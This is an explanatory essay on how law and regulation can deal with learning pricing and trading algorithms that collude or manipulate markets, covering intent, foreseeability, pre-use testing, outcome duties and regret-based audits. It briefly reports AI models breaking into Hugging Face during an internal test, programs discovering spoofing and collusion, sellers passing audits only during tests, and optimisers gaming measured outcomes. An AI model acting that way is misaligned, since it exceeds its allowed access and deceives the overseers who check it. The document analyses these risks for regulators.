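These decisions are weaker precedents for pricing and trading than they look. European data-protection law makes an organisation responsible for achieving certain results, and choosing an AI system counts as choosing how to process the data. The regulator doesn't have to show that anybody agreed to anything or meant harm. Reed and colleagues think that even this duty becomes something like due diligence in practice, since regulators are often more lenient with firms that followed their guidance. Rejecting the autonomy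 defence establishes that the firm is responsible for what its program did, but in competition and manipulation law a prosecutor must still show that those actions were an offence.

### Agreement

A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy". Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, explains that US courts have long treated tacit coordination as lawful, both because of this requirement and because a wider ban might deter firms from competing independently. European law also requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

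For example, two petrol stations might face each other across a road. Each owner can see the other's prices and knows that the other would match a cut within the hour, so neither cuts. Customers pay more than they would if the two competed hard. Courts hesitate to intervene in such cases because they could hardly order the owners to stop looking across the road, or to set prices as if they had not looked.

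Now suppose that each owner installs a Q-learning program and tells it to maximise profit, and the programs learn to punish price cuts. Each owner decided only to use the software, and would have done so whatever the other did. The owners have never communicated, so a prosecutor cannot point to an agreement. Glad does not dispute this, accepting in the speech that section 1 requires a meeting of minds and saying that the cases depend on whether competitors agreed among themselves.

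Glad's hardest example is a language model that two competitors both use. If each gives it confidential data and understands that the data will affect the prices recommended to the other, an agreement may exist. The sellers that Fish and colleagues tested ran on the same model but would not fit this example, because they gave it no confidential data about each other. AB 325 might not cover them either. Such a model could well count as a common pricing algorithm, but the plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy.

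Some academics would fill the gap by treating advanced algorithms as economic agents that can themselves form criminal intent. Chen thinks this misunderstands these algorithms, because their behaviour comes from their data and design, which regulators can address directly.

Gardner and Londoño accept that tacit collusion can happen but deny that it calls for a new law. They argue that humans have had reasons to collude tacitly for centuries, and that the best protection is to make it easier for competitors to enter the market. They add that the experiments found collusion only in narrow conditions, and that random entry by new competitors disrupted it most. Entry does disrupt collusion, but they overstate how much, since much of the collusion in the original experiment survived entry and exit. Making entry easier also has limits as a remedy, because a small town may only have room for two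 petrol stations, no matter how few permits a third would need.

*AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's CMA, notes that the authority may be able to deal with coordination through a market investigation, without showing that the firms reached any understanding. This power already exists in law and is used after a problem appears, so it supports the view. But it differs from the general prohibitions that Glad relies on, because it aims to repair a market rather than punish anyone.

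### Scienter

Antitrust prosecutors can prove intent more easily than agreement. Glad points out that they need to prove only that the conduct was intentional, not that the defendant knew it was a crime. In market manipulation cases, intent is often the harder part to prove. A 2010 US statute bans spoofing, defined as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades on it. Traders constantly cancel orders for good reasons, so whether a cancelled order counts as spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing it.

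Prosecutors have proved intent against people who used software. In 2015, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, became the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. The programmer who had built the trading software testified that Coscia asked for orders that would work like a decoy.

If a program learned the same pattern on its own, there would be no such request. Its owner would have told it to make money, and it would have learned to place and cancel large orders because doing so was profitable. A prosecutor could prove every order and cancellation and still have no evidence that a person intended them. The simulated trader that took losses to move a benchmark raises the same difficulty, which is one reason some scholars want to define manipulation without requiring intent.

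For some other kinds of manipulation, US courts generally accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring an obvious danger, as sufficient for liability. That standard may apply to a firm that put a learning program into a live market with no checks, but it is much less likely to apply to one that ran sensible tests and missed the strategy.

### Foreseeability

A person who sues for negligence must show that the harm was of a kind the defendant should have foreseen. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, whom Reed and colleagues cite, argues that users cannot foresee many, perhaps most, AI errors unless the system is explainable. If he is right, an optimiser's owner could often escape liability because nobody could have foreseen its strategy.

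Whether a firm is liable for a strategy it did not predict depends a lot on how precisely a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case from 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable. If courts treat optimisers in the same way, a claimant will not need to show that the firm should have predicted the exact strategy. An agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test would be a foreseeable kind of accident by now, even if the way it got in was new.

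Foreseeability is therefore probably the easiest of the three requirements to meet, and it gets easier with every published experiment and incident. Reed and colleagues point out, however, that a model's developer may know its weaknesses without knowing how others will use it, while its users don't know those weaknesses. A risk can also arise when several companies' products interact in a way that none of the companies could have foreseen alone.

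The other complication, which matters more for prices, is that negligence law mainly protects people from injury and damage to property. In Britain and the United States, it rarely compensates a stranger's purely financial loss. A shopper who paid too much would struggle to sue for negligence even if the shop had foreseen the overcharge.

### Firms that see the results and carry on

Defenders of existing law can reply that a firm soon learns what its program is doing. Suppose a trading program starts spoofing in January, compliance staff notice the pattern in March, and the firm leaves the program running until June. A court could infer that by March the firm knew about the spoofing and wanted it to continue. Glad similarly argues that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge.

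This reply largely resolves the problem of scienter, and it does even better on foreseeability, since a firm that has seen one accident can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. It does nothing about the trades between January and March. It also depends on someone monitoring the algorithm. Reed and colleagues observe that firms will tend to prefer ignorance, because thorough monitoring produces evidence against them, while limited monitoring lets them plausibly claim they didn't know. SCOCAblog raises the same concern about proposals to hold firms liable for algorithms that they know, or should know, facilitate collusion. US courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but only if the defendant already suspected the truth and avoided confirming it.

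A firm may not learn much from the results either, because higher prices and profits could mean that the program forecasts demand well. Language models leave better evidence than Q-learning tables because they can write notes. In Lee's experiment, some sellers described their high prices as a stable cooperative equilibrium, and a manager who read that could not easily claim to have misunderstood.

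But under section 1 that manager's knowledge is not enough. Lawyers also call tacit collusion conscious parallelism, and the firms in it usually know that they are keeping prices up together. SCOCAblog notes that courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, such as an exchange of sensitive information or a shared pricing mechanism, but not from parallel conduct alone. Two petrol station owners could each read their program's notes, understand why prices stay high, and leave the programs running for years without breaking the Sherman Act. To win a case, a prosecutor would need further evidence, such as a message in which one owner promised to keep the program on if the other did the same.

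## The view that algorithms should be examined or restricted before use

Courts cannot observe a manager's pricing strategy. When two petrol stations facing each other both charge a high price, a judge has little evidence beyond the prices, which could result from a threat to punish any cut or from a rise in the cost of fuel. Harrington (2019) argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that this is why US law punishes the communication that produces collusion rather than the collusion itself. A program's strategy is easier to observe because it exists in code and data that an examiner can, in principle, inspect.

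An examiner can also copy the program and run the copy on situations that have never occurred. Calvano and colleagues did something similar when they forced one seller to cut its price and watched how the other responded. They could repeat the experiment thousands of times without overcharging any customers. A human manager who was questioned repeatedly would remember the earlier questions and have good reason to answer later ones carefully.

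The argument for regulating algorithms before use is most persuasive where existing law does not prohibit the harm. If collusion that programs learn by themselves is lawful, prosecutors can't deter it by threatening to punish it later. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, finds a similar gap in EU competition law and recommends constraints on how firms design pricing algorithms, mandatory audits and compliance certificates. But Brambilla also says there are no documented cases of self-learning programs colluding on their own, so many firms would be paying to prevent a harm known mainly from simulations. In a 2017 European Commission inquiry that Brambilla cites, 53% of responding retailers tracked competitors' online prices, and 67% of those used software to do it. That is about a third of respondents, though not all of those firms let the software set prices.

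### Harrington's forbidden properties

Harrington uses the economists' definition of collusion, under which high prices count as collusion only if rivals would punish a price cut. An examiner must therefore look at how a program responds to its rivals, whatever price it charges.

Under the proposal, the law would ban any pricing algorithm with certain listed properties. A prosecutor would have to prove that the algorithm had a forbidden property, but not that there had been any agreement. Harrington illustrates this with a market that has only two prices, competitive and collusive. Every strategy that sustains the collusive price makes a seller's price depend on what its rival charged last time, and this dependence would be the forbidden property. A program could still charge either price, but it could no longer punish a rival for charging the competitive one. Harrington does not recommend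 this ban for real markets, where firms have legitimate reasons to look at competitors' prices.

Investigators could look for a forbidden property by reading the code, which Harrington calls static testing. This may work for the table a Q-learning seller uses, but it is little use for a neural network, because nobody can trace the network's choices through the code. Harrington therefore expects investigators to rely mostly on dynamic testing.

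Suppose a program charges £10 when its rival last charged £10. The tester lowers the rival's price to £9.50, keeping costs and demand the same, and the program drops its price to £8. The tester then restores the rival's price to £10 and checks whether the program's price goes back up. If it does, and the pattern holds across a representative sample of cost and demand conditions, the program probably has a punishment built into its strategy. A drop to £9.50 would be harder to interpret, because it could be ordinary price matching. Harrington acknowledges that testers can try only a fraction of the possible inputs, and that a program that keeps learning may have changed since it aroused suspicion.

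Harrington suggests that firms run the same test themselves by programming the learning algorithm to check its pricing strategy periodically and, where feasible, to avoid adopting a forbidden one, so the proposal doesn't need a licensing office. Managers get a definite rule to follow before any harm occurs, and courts can apply the same test afterwards.

To judge whether a property belongs on the list, Harrington uses a likelihood ratio:

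likelihood ratio = probability that a collusive algorithm fails the test ÷ probability that a competitive algorithm fails it

If 90% of collusive algorithms fail the test and 5% of competitive ones do, the ratio is 18, which is too low to justify testing every shop. Among the 10,000 pricing programs imagined earlier, of which 20 kept prices too high, 18 of those 20 would fail, but so would 499 of the rest. Only about one failure in 29 would be a collusive program. If the authority instead tested programs only in markets where it already suspected that about half were collusive, some 95% of the failures would be collusive. On those figures, the test works much better for investigating suspicious markets than as a condition of entry for everyone.

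Harrington is hopeful about finding properties with a high ratio because the useful features of pricing software seem to differ from the harmful ones. The software helps a firm to estimate demand, find the best price, adjust quickly and tailor prices to customers, and none of this requires influencing what a rival will charge. Some of it makes collusion harder, because experimenting with prices to learn about demand disrupts coordination, and rivals cannot easily monitor prices that differ from customer to customer. Harrington calls this a first cut. If the useful and harmful features turned out to be the same, a ban would either catch almost nobody or discourage competition.

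The paper describes how researchers could produce a list of forbidden properties, though it does not supply a finished one. They would first run learning algorithms in many simulated markets and record whether each run ends in competitive or collusive prices. Next they would look for properties that appear only in the collusive runs. Finally, they would rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden, to check that high prices become rarer and that competitive prices are not distorted. The second step looks the hardest, given that Calvano and colleagues could not describe a typical strategy even though they could inspect every seller's table.

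The United States might not need a new statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition", and Harrington thinks the commission could use it against forbidden algorithms without proving an agreement.

### Testing rules for trading algorithms

Trading firms in the EU already have to test their algorithms before use under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually called RTS 6. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must have a testing method that ensures the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from its live systems. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the launch.

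These are standards in the legal sense. They do not list forbidden strategies, so they can cover one that nobody has thought of. They also leave most of the judgement to the firm, which designs the tests, runs them and decides whether the algorithm has passed. A firm remains fully responsible for software it buys from someone else.

In 2022 the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) surveyed and interviewed a sample of high-frequency trading firms to find out what these rules apply to in practice. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023) reports that 80% to 100% of these firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. This component was almost always used only to predict a price, often from hundreds or thousands of variables. Programmers had written the rest by hand. For example, if the model predicts that a share will cost more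 in a second, a fixed line of code sends an order to buy.

None of the firms used reinforcement learning, in which the program would choose the action as well. A program that can only buy when it predicts a rise cannot discover that placing and cancelling decoy orders is profitable, so the firms had in effect limited their algorithms' strategies without trying to list the bad ones. However, most of them thought reinforcement learning might become promising, and the AFM considers it likely that such a program would learn to manipulate the market if doing so were profitable. The sample was small, and the findings are now four years old.

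Even the simpler algorithms were difficult to test. The AFM observed that it may be impossible to know how a machine-learning algorithm will trade without running it, and that a realistic test would have to include how other firms' algorithms would react. Firms told the AFM that regulators should judge an algorithm by its orders and trades, and that the firms' own surveillance systems would catch bad behaviour. The AFM replied that firms with such systems still have a duty to make sure beforehand that their algorithms behave as intended.

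Supervisors have also had to decide when a firm must retest an algorithm. A model that a firm retrains weekly may act differently each time, and the AFM asks when an updated algorithm becomes a new one. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, published guidance for national supervisors, whose practice had diverged on testing and other matters (ESMA, 2026). According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a firm must retest after any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour. Another law firm, Linklaters, highlights a warning that many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested.

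### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends checks before use far beyond finance. It requires a conformity assessment for every "high-risk" AI system, in which the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that the EU already regulates. Others are high-risk because of how they are used, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Ordinary shop pricing and securities trading are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act is relevant here mainly as a large trial of checking algorithms before use.

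For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems. The original wording of the European Commission's *Article 43*, since amended, requires assessment by an outside body only for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces. Even then, providers can assess their own systems if they have fully applied official technical standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure.

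A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that a system makes as it continues to learn in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. For example, a provider could document that a credit-scoring model will update its weights every month. The exception would not cover a strategy that the provider had not foreseen, because the provider could not have documented it.

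None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed this part. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now apply as follows:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
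| AI in products that the EU already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and of national arrangements for assessment. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Testing algorithms before use requires criteria, and after more than three years the EU still lacked most of them for uses as familiar as hiring and lending. A list of forbidden pricing strategies would probably take at least as long to prepare.

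In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed three measures that would let the government block dangerous frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. None had become law by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer. All three would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That could matter more than a check at release, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

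### Restrictions that need no prediction of the strategy

A regulator can also make whole classes of strategies impossible or unprofitable without knowing what they are. For example, before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, RTS 6 requires it to set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of markets it uses.

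A position limit could have stopped the benchmark manipulation described earlier, in which a trader lost $12,000 on trades to gain $30,000 on contracts. If the limit had cut the contracts to a third, the gain would have been $10,000 and the scheme would have lost $2,000. But the limit would also keep legitimate strategies small. Because the firm chooses its own limits, it may set them too high to prevent much manipulation. A limit on one algorithm also doesn't restrict contracts held elsewhere in the firm.

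The most powerful restriction on pricing programs limits the data they may react to. The small seller with 15 prices had about 10²⁶⁴ possible strategies because it could remember the last pair of prices. Without memory, it has only 15 strategies, each of which always charges the same price, and none can punish a rival. In the original experiment, sellers without memory earned little extra profit.

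Such a ban would harm customers, because a shop whose program has no data on competitors' prices cannot match a rival's cut from £10 to £8, and matching is a large part of how competition works. The ban might also fail to keep rivals' prices hidden. In the simulated market, a seller charging 1.78 serves 41% of potential customers if its rival charges the same, but only 25% if the rival drops to 1.54. A program with data only on its own sales could therefore infer the price cut, at least while demand is steady. Harrington describes the same difficulty with discrimination, where a program without data on race can often infer it from a person's address, income and education.

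A narrower limit, like the one in RealPage's settlement, covers only competitors' confidential data. It prevents strategies that rely on a shared intermediary and does customers little harm, but it does not affect two programs that track each other's public prices.

Slowing down trading removes strategies that depend on speed. Exchanges usually match orders as they arrive. In a batch auction, the exchange instead collects orders for, say, one second and then executes them together at a single price. A program gains nothing by reacting a thousandth of a second before everyone else. If the exchange also hides the orders until the batch closes, a trader who places a decoy and cancels it before then misleads nobody. But investors wait longer to trade, and a firm that offsets its risk in another market can lose money if prices there move during the wait.

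Batching would also slow down learning in a live market. A trading program that needed 850,000 periods to learn, as the simulated sellers did, would take about 14 minutes at a thousand periods a second, but about 36 trading days of six and a half hours at one auction a second. That would give a supervisor more time to notice a problem, unless the firm had already trained the program in a simulation. Limiting how often shops change prices is riskier, because Western Australia's once-a-day price changes seem to have helped petrol stations collude.

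A charge on cancelled orders is aimed at spoofing, and EU law lets member states allow exchanges to charge more for cancelled orders than for executed ones. Suppose a program places and cancels 50 decoy orders to earn an extra $20 on one real trade. A charge of 50 cents per cancellation would cost it $25, so the scheme would lose money.

Honest dealers would pay the same charge, because they constantly offer to buy and sell and have to update their offers as prices move. A dealer that cancels 95 of every 100 orders would pay $47.50, and would probably recover the money from investors by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. A spoofer that stood to make $500 would pay the charge and carry on. A learning program might also discover that it could reduce the charge by using two large decoys, which work as well as 50 small ones, unless the exchange based the charge on the value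 of the orders. Manipulating a benchmark through real trades would cost no more than before, because it doesn't require cancellations.

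## The view that rules should target outcomes

Supporters of outcome-based rules argue that lawmakers who cannot foresee how a harm will happen can often still name the harm, so they should forbid it and leave the firm to prevent it. For example, a ban on the real trades that move a benchmark might miss whatever method a program finds next, whereas a rule against distorting the benchmark would cover every method.

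A pricing program has too many possible strategies for anyone to list, but most of the ways they could hurt customers involve overcharging them. The firm is also better placed than a regulator to choose the precautions, because it picks the program's objective, sees the results every day and can switch the program off. If it later finds a better safeguard, it can adopt it without waiting for a new rule.

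Outcome rules also spare courts from having to decide whether a machine took reasonable care. To decide this about a person, a judge imagines being in that person's position. Reed and colleagues point out that a judge cannot do this for an AI system, and they suggest that AI should, for now, have to perform at least as well as a human would. If the law requires a result, a court only has to decide whether the firm achieved it, and the test is the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

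A legislature could target outcomes by defining an offence by its effect, requiring firms to achieve stated results, or making them liable for harm even without proof of fault.

### Offences defined by effect

Legislators wrote most manipulation offences with a human trader in mind. In an article summarised in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, argues that manipulation law has always assumed somebody who intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents directly threaten that assumption. Goldstein (2026), in a paper for a European Central Bank forum, similarly argues that regulators look for communication or intent as signs of collusion because people would struggle to collude without explicit coordination, but that trading algorithms may not need it.

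*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime*, a study of the EU's market abuse rules, proposes replacing the intent requirement in the definition of manipulation with a test of harm to the market. According to *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), the genetic algorithm mentioned earlier discovered a pump-and-dump, in which a trader buys to push a price up, others follow the trend, and the trader sells to them before the price falls. Under a harm test, a prosecutor in such a case would need to show only what the trades did to the market, not that anyone intended it.

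The hard part is defining the harm, because honest trades move prices too. A pension fund that buys a large stake may raise a share's price by three cents, just as a manipulator might. One test is whether the trades made commercial sense apart from their effect on the price. The trader that lost $12,000 on its trades to gain $30,000 on its contracts would fail, while a pension fund that wanted to own the shares would pass. A court could apply the test to account records without knowing anyone's intent. The test would work less well for the pump-and-dump, because most speculators also buy in the hope of selling at a higher price.

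It is also hard to justify imprisoning people for effects they neither intended nor foresaw. A legislature could keep the intent requirement for criminal cases and rely on harm alone for civil orders and repayment.

Sometimes no single firm produces the effect. If ten firms' programs all sell when a price falls, the market may drop sharply even though each sale alone would have done little. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* raises the question of whether supervisors need additional powers when interactions between models disrupt a market. Defining an offence by its effect doesn't settle that question, because a court must still decide which firm, if any, caused the effect.

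### Required results in UK financial services

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already regulates partly by outcomes. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes selling products that meet customers' needs and offer fair value. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for particular areas of a firm and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

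Suppose a bank uses a program to maximise profit on savings accounts, and the program learns that customers who rarely log in will tolerate a lower rate. It pays them 1% and everyone else 4%. No regulator would have thought to ban the use of login frequency, but under a rule that targets outcomes, the bank would still have to show that the 1% account was fair value.

*The Mills Review* (2026), commissioned by the FCA's board, considers how well these duties will work as firms delegate more to AI. Mills describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest three, AI is a tool, works alongside a person, or makes recommendations for a person to decide on. At the fourth, it prepares actions that a person authorises. At the fifth, it acts continuously within set limits while a person monitors the results. Mills finds that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime work well at the lowest three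 levels, become harder to apply at the fourth and come under real pressure at the fifth.

The difficulty at the fifth level is mostly in getting evidence. A program might make thousands of small decisions for a customer who consented once, at the start, and who could lose money before noticing. Personalised prices make it harder to tell a helpful adjustment from one that just takes more money. If the savings program gave every customer a different rate and changed it weekly, the bank and the FCA would have no standard rate to compare each customer's rate with.

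Mills nevertheless wants to keep the framework, and writes that firms and individuals remain accountable even when they do not directly control a model's behaviour. The review recommends that the FCA clarify how firms should prove good outcomes and what counts as reasonable steps. The FCA has not yet settled how it would treat a firm that took every sensible precaution and still harmed its customers. Reed and colleagues note that the FCA's earlier documents suggested it would be unlikely to accept AI autonomy as a defence, but that the review leaves the matter to future liability reform. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects both regimes to be clarified but otherwise unchanged, and expects a publication on "good and poor practice" later in 2026.

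A firm that must deliver a result also has a reason to demand help from its suppliers. Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a financial firm must make sure its IT suppliers disclose developments that could affect their service and give the firm and the regulator access to relevant data. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering terms written for financial firms, but expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making similar promises, because the main risk is an action that the supplier cannot predict either.

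### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. In many legal systems, the owner of a tiger that escapes and injures somebody must pay no matter how strong the cage was. If the same rule had applied to AI agents, Hugging Face could have claimed its costs from OpenAI without showing that the test environment was carelessly built.

The economic argument is that a firm that expects to pay for harm will look for ways to prevent it. Suppose a program would add £1 million to a firm's profit but has a 10% chance of causing £8 million of harm. The expected harm is £800,000. A £150,000 test that halved that chance would save the firm £400,000 on average, so the firm would have good reason to buy it. Nobody in government would need to know what the test checks for. Under negligence law, the firm would pay only if a court decided that it should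 have run the test, and the court would have little basis for deciding this if the strategy was new.

The incentive weakens if the firm cannot pay in full. If it has only £2 million, its expected bill is £200,000 and the test saves it only £100,000, so it will probably skip the test. The result is the same if victims can trace only a quarter of the harm to the program. Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem if insurers could price a risk with so little history.

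Product liability is the most familiar form of strict liability for businesses. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) agrees with the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin that it is a good way to think about harm from AI software, but finds it unclear how robust this approach will be, because product liability is difficult to apply to software at all. The paper also suggests that developers' standard practice of training models to follow human values could help courts evaluate a product. That would give courts a workable test, but judging a product by industry practice comes close to asking whether the developer was careful.

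Strict liability also does not define what counts as harm. A tiger's victim has an obvious injury, but a customer who paid £6 for lunch may have paid a competitive price or an inflated one. Before a legislature could make sellers liable for overcharging, it would need a way to tell inflated prices from competitive ones.

### A measurable standard for competitive prices

In 1988 the US judge Stephen Breyer wrote that it was close to impossible to devise a remedy that courts could enforce against tacit collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a standard that a seller could meet and an auditor could check. It requires a seller's prices to be close to the best response to its rivals' actual prices.

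They measure the shortfall by calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned per round by consistently replacing each price it used with the best alternative:

calibrated regret = the largest value, over all σ, of (1/T) × Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and c is its cost per unit. The function xₜ(p) gives the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price p, given its rivals' actual prices. The symbol σ stands for a replacement scheme, such as changing every £6 price to £5 and keeping every £4 price. The sum Σ is over all rounds.

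For example, a café can charge £4, £5 or £6 for a lunch that costs it £2. On days 2 and 4, which are busy, the café and its rival across the street both charge £6.

| Day | Price charged | If it charged £4 | If it charged £5 | If it charged £6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (quiet) | £4 | 30 sales, £60 profit | 10 sales, £30 profit | 5 sales, £20 profit |
| 2 (busy) | £6 | 45 sales, £90 profit | 40 sales, £120 profit | 25 sales, £100 profit |
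| 3 (quiet) | £4 | 30 sales, £60 profit | 10 sales, £30 profit | 5 sales, £20 profit |
| 4 (busy) | £6 | 45 sales, £90 profit | 40 sales, £120 profit | 25 sales, £100 profit |

The café earned £320 in total. On the days it charged £4, no other price would have earned more. On each day it charged £6, it would have earned £20 more at £5. The best replacement scheme would therefore have added £40 over the four days, so the calibrated regret is £10 a day.

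A simpler measure would compare the café's earnings with what the best single price would have earned. No single price would have earned more than £300 over the four days, so the café would look blameless. It beats every fixed price because it knows which days are busy, and that advantage hides its failure to undercut its rival on those days. Partly for this reason, Hartline and colleagues chose calibrated regret, which allows sellers to respond to busy days but requires them to do so competitively.

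The formula holds the rival's prices at their actual levels, so a seller cannot excuse a high price by saying that a cut would have started a price war. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a seller at the monopoly price could have gained 0.030 a period by dropping to the competitive price while its rival's price stayed the same, so its calibrated regret would be at least that much, about 9% of its profit. Two human petrol station owners who keep prices high because each expects the other to match a cut would also fail the standard. If it applied only to algorithms, it would hold them to a stricter rule than people.

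### The data behind the audit

The table shows how much the café would have sold at prices it did not charge. A real auditor would not have these figures. To estimate them, Hartline and colleagues require a seller's program to choose its prices partly at random and to log, in each round, the probability it gave to each price, the price it charged, and how much it sold.

Suppose the café charges £5 on a tenth of busy days, chosen at random, and sells 40 lunches each time. The auditor records 40 ÷ 0.1 = 400 for those days and 0 for the other busy days. The average is 40, the correct figure for sales at £5. The auditor does the same for every price, estimates the regret, adds a margin of error and compares the total with a limit.

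This takes a lot of data. With three prices, each charged at least 10% of the time, the paper's formula implies about 5.1 million rounds to bring the margin of error down to 5% of the highest price, at 95% confidence. A website that sets a price every second would need two months, and a café that sets one a day would need about 14,000 years. Random pricing also costs the seller money, and cutting the minimum for each price from 10% to 1% would reduce that cost but require 84 times as much data.

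A seller can pass the audit whatever its rivals do. The paper relies on earlier mathematical results showing that certain learning algorithms bring expected calibrated regret towards zero against any sequence of rivals' prices and any pattern of demand. Roughly, such a seller can run a separate learner for each price. The learner for £6 uses data from the rounds in which the seller charged £6, and moves the seller towards £5 if £5 would have earned more. The seller doesn't have to make a good profit or know how its rivals set their prices, since the audit compares its profit only with what its own alternative prices would have earned.

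Each seller's liability depends on its own conduct. If every seller passes, prices should approach a competitive equilibrium, but they can end up high if only one seller passes.

The regulator doesn't need to read any code, because the log contains all the evidence. Hartline and colleagues add that code reviews are expensive and put trade secrets at risk. A log from real sales also makes it harder for a seller to comply only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did in the emissions scandal. The seller could lie about its probabilities, but the researchers note that cryptography can commit it to drawing prices with the probabilities it reports.

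In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) adds that complying should not take too much computing, and that sellers should remain free to optimise and use what they know. The audit largely meets these aims for programs that already learn from frequent sales, but a seller can fail it merely by pricing badly.

### Changes in the 2025 version

Many sellers never use certain prices. They may prefer £2.99 to £3.00, or avoid the number 13. The original audit would have failed them for lack of data, even if they priced competitively. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement to try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the rest of the data allow.

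If the café never tried £5 on busy days but sometimes tried £4 and sold 45 lunches, the auditor would assume that the café could also have sold 45 at £5, the maximum possible given that raising a price does not increase sales. That would have earned £135, so the café's regret on a busy day would count as £35 instead of £20. The seller passes if its regret is low even on this pessimistic assumption. Otherwise, it can lower the estimate by trying more prices.

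The 2025 paper also strengthened the case against comparing sellers with the best single price. The café could beat that measure because it had private information about demand, but Hartline and colleagues showed that the measure can fail even when nobody has private information. They constructed a market in which one seller uses a common kind of learning algorithm and the other leads it into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and neither earns less than it would have by charging the best single price.

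Hartline and colleagues state explicitly that the audit assesses what happened, not the program that caused it. Suppose a seller owns two algorithms, one collusive and one competitive, and tosses a coin to choose between them. If the toss picks the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. Hartline and colleagues prove that an auditor with only the observable data could not reliably judge the algorithm itself, though some people will find this approach too lenient.

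### How outcome duties soften

Reed and colleagues argue that in data-protection law a duty to achieve results softens into a duty of due diligence, and this softening also affects UK financial regulation. Once a regulator publishes guidance, its enforcement policy often states or implies that a firm which followed the guidance will only have to put things right for the future. The regulator also finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, because firms comply mainly by setting up control systems, which can reduce risks but not remove them. The resulting duty is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

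This objection is serious when firms use optimisers. Guidance mostly describes risks the regulator already knows about. If a program finds a strategy nobody foresaw, the firm may have followed all the guidance and still caused harm. The firm then gets leniency in the kind of case that outcome rules were supposed to handle better.

Defenders can reply that leniency reduces the penalty without excusing the breach. The firm must still end the breach, and the regulator doesn't first have to prove intent or carelessness. Some leniency is useful, because firms have a reason to hide failures if they expect a heavy fine for each one. Britain's data-protection regulator rewards firms that report their own failures, but its policy, which Reed and colleagues quote, allows it to use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases.

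A regulator could also take back the gain in every case it catches and fine only careless firms. If a program overcharged customers by £3 million, the firm would repay £3 million however diligent it had been. That would remove the profit from harm only if the regulator caught every case. If it caught one in three, a firm that only ever had to repay would keep an average of £2 million of every £3 million, and would have little reason to look closely at what its program was doing. Softening the rule this way therefore weakens the incentive to prevent an unknown strategy more than it weakens the regulator's power to stop the strategy once somebody notices it.

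### Optimising for the measure

A regulator that penalises firms based on a measured outcome gives them a second objective with gaps that an optimiser can exploit. If the FCA judged banks by the number of complaints, a bank could improve its figures by treating customers better or by hiding the complaints form. Rewarding a program for fewer complaints would not favour better treatment over hiding the form. Mills warns that over-optimising for performance is likely to produce unintended outcomes at scale, especially when decisions are too personalised to compare easily.

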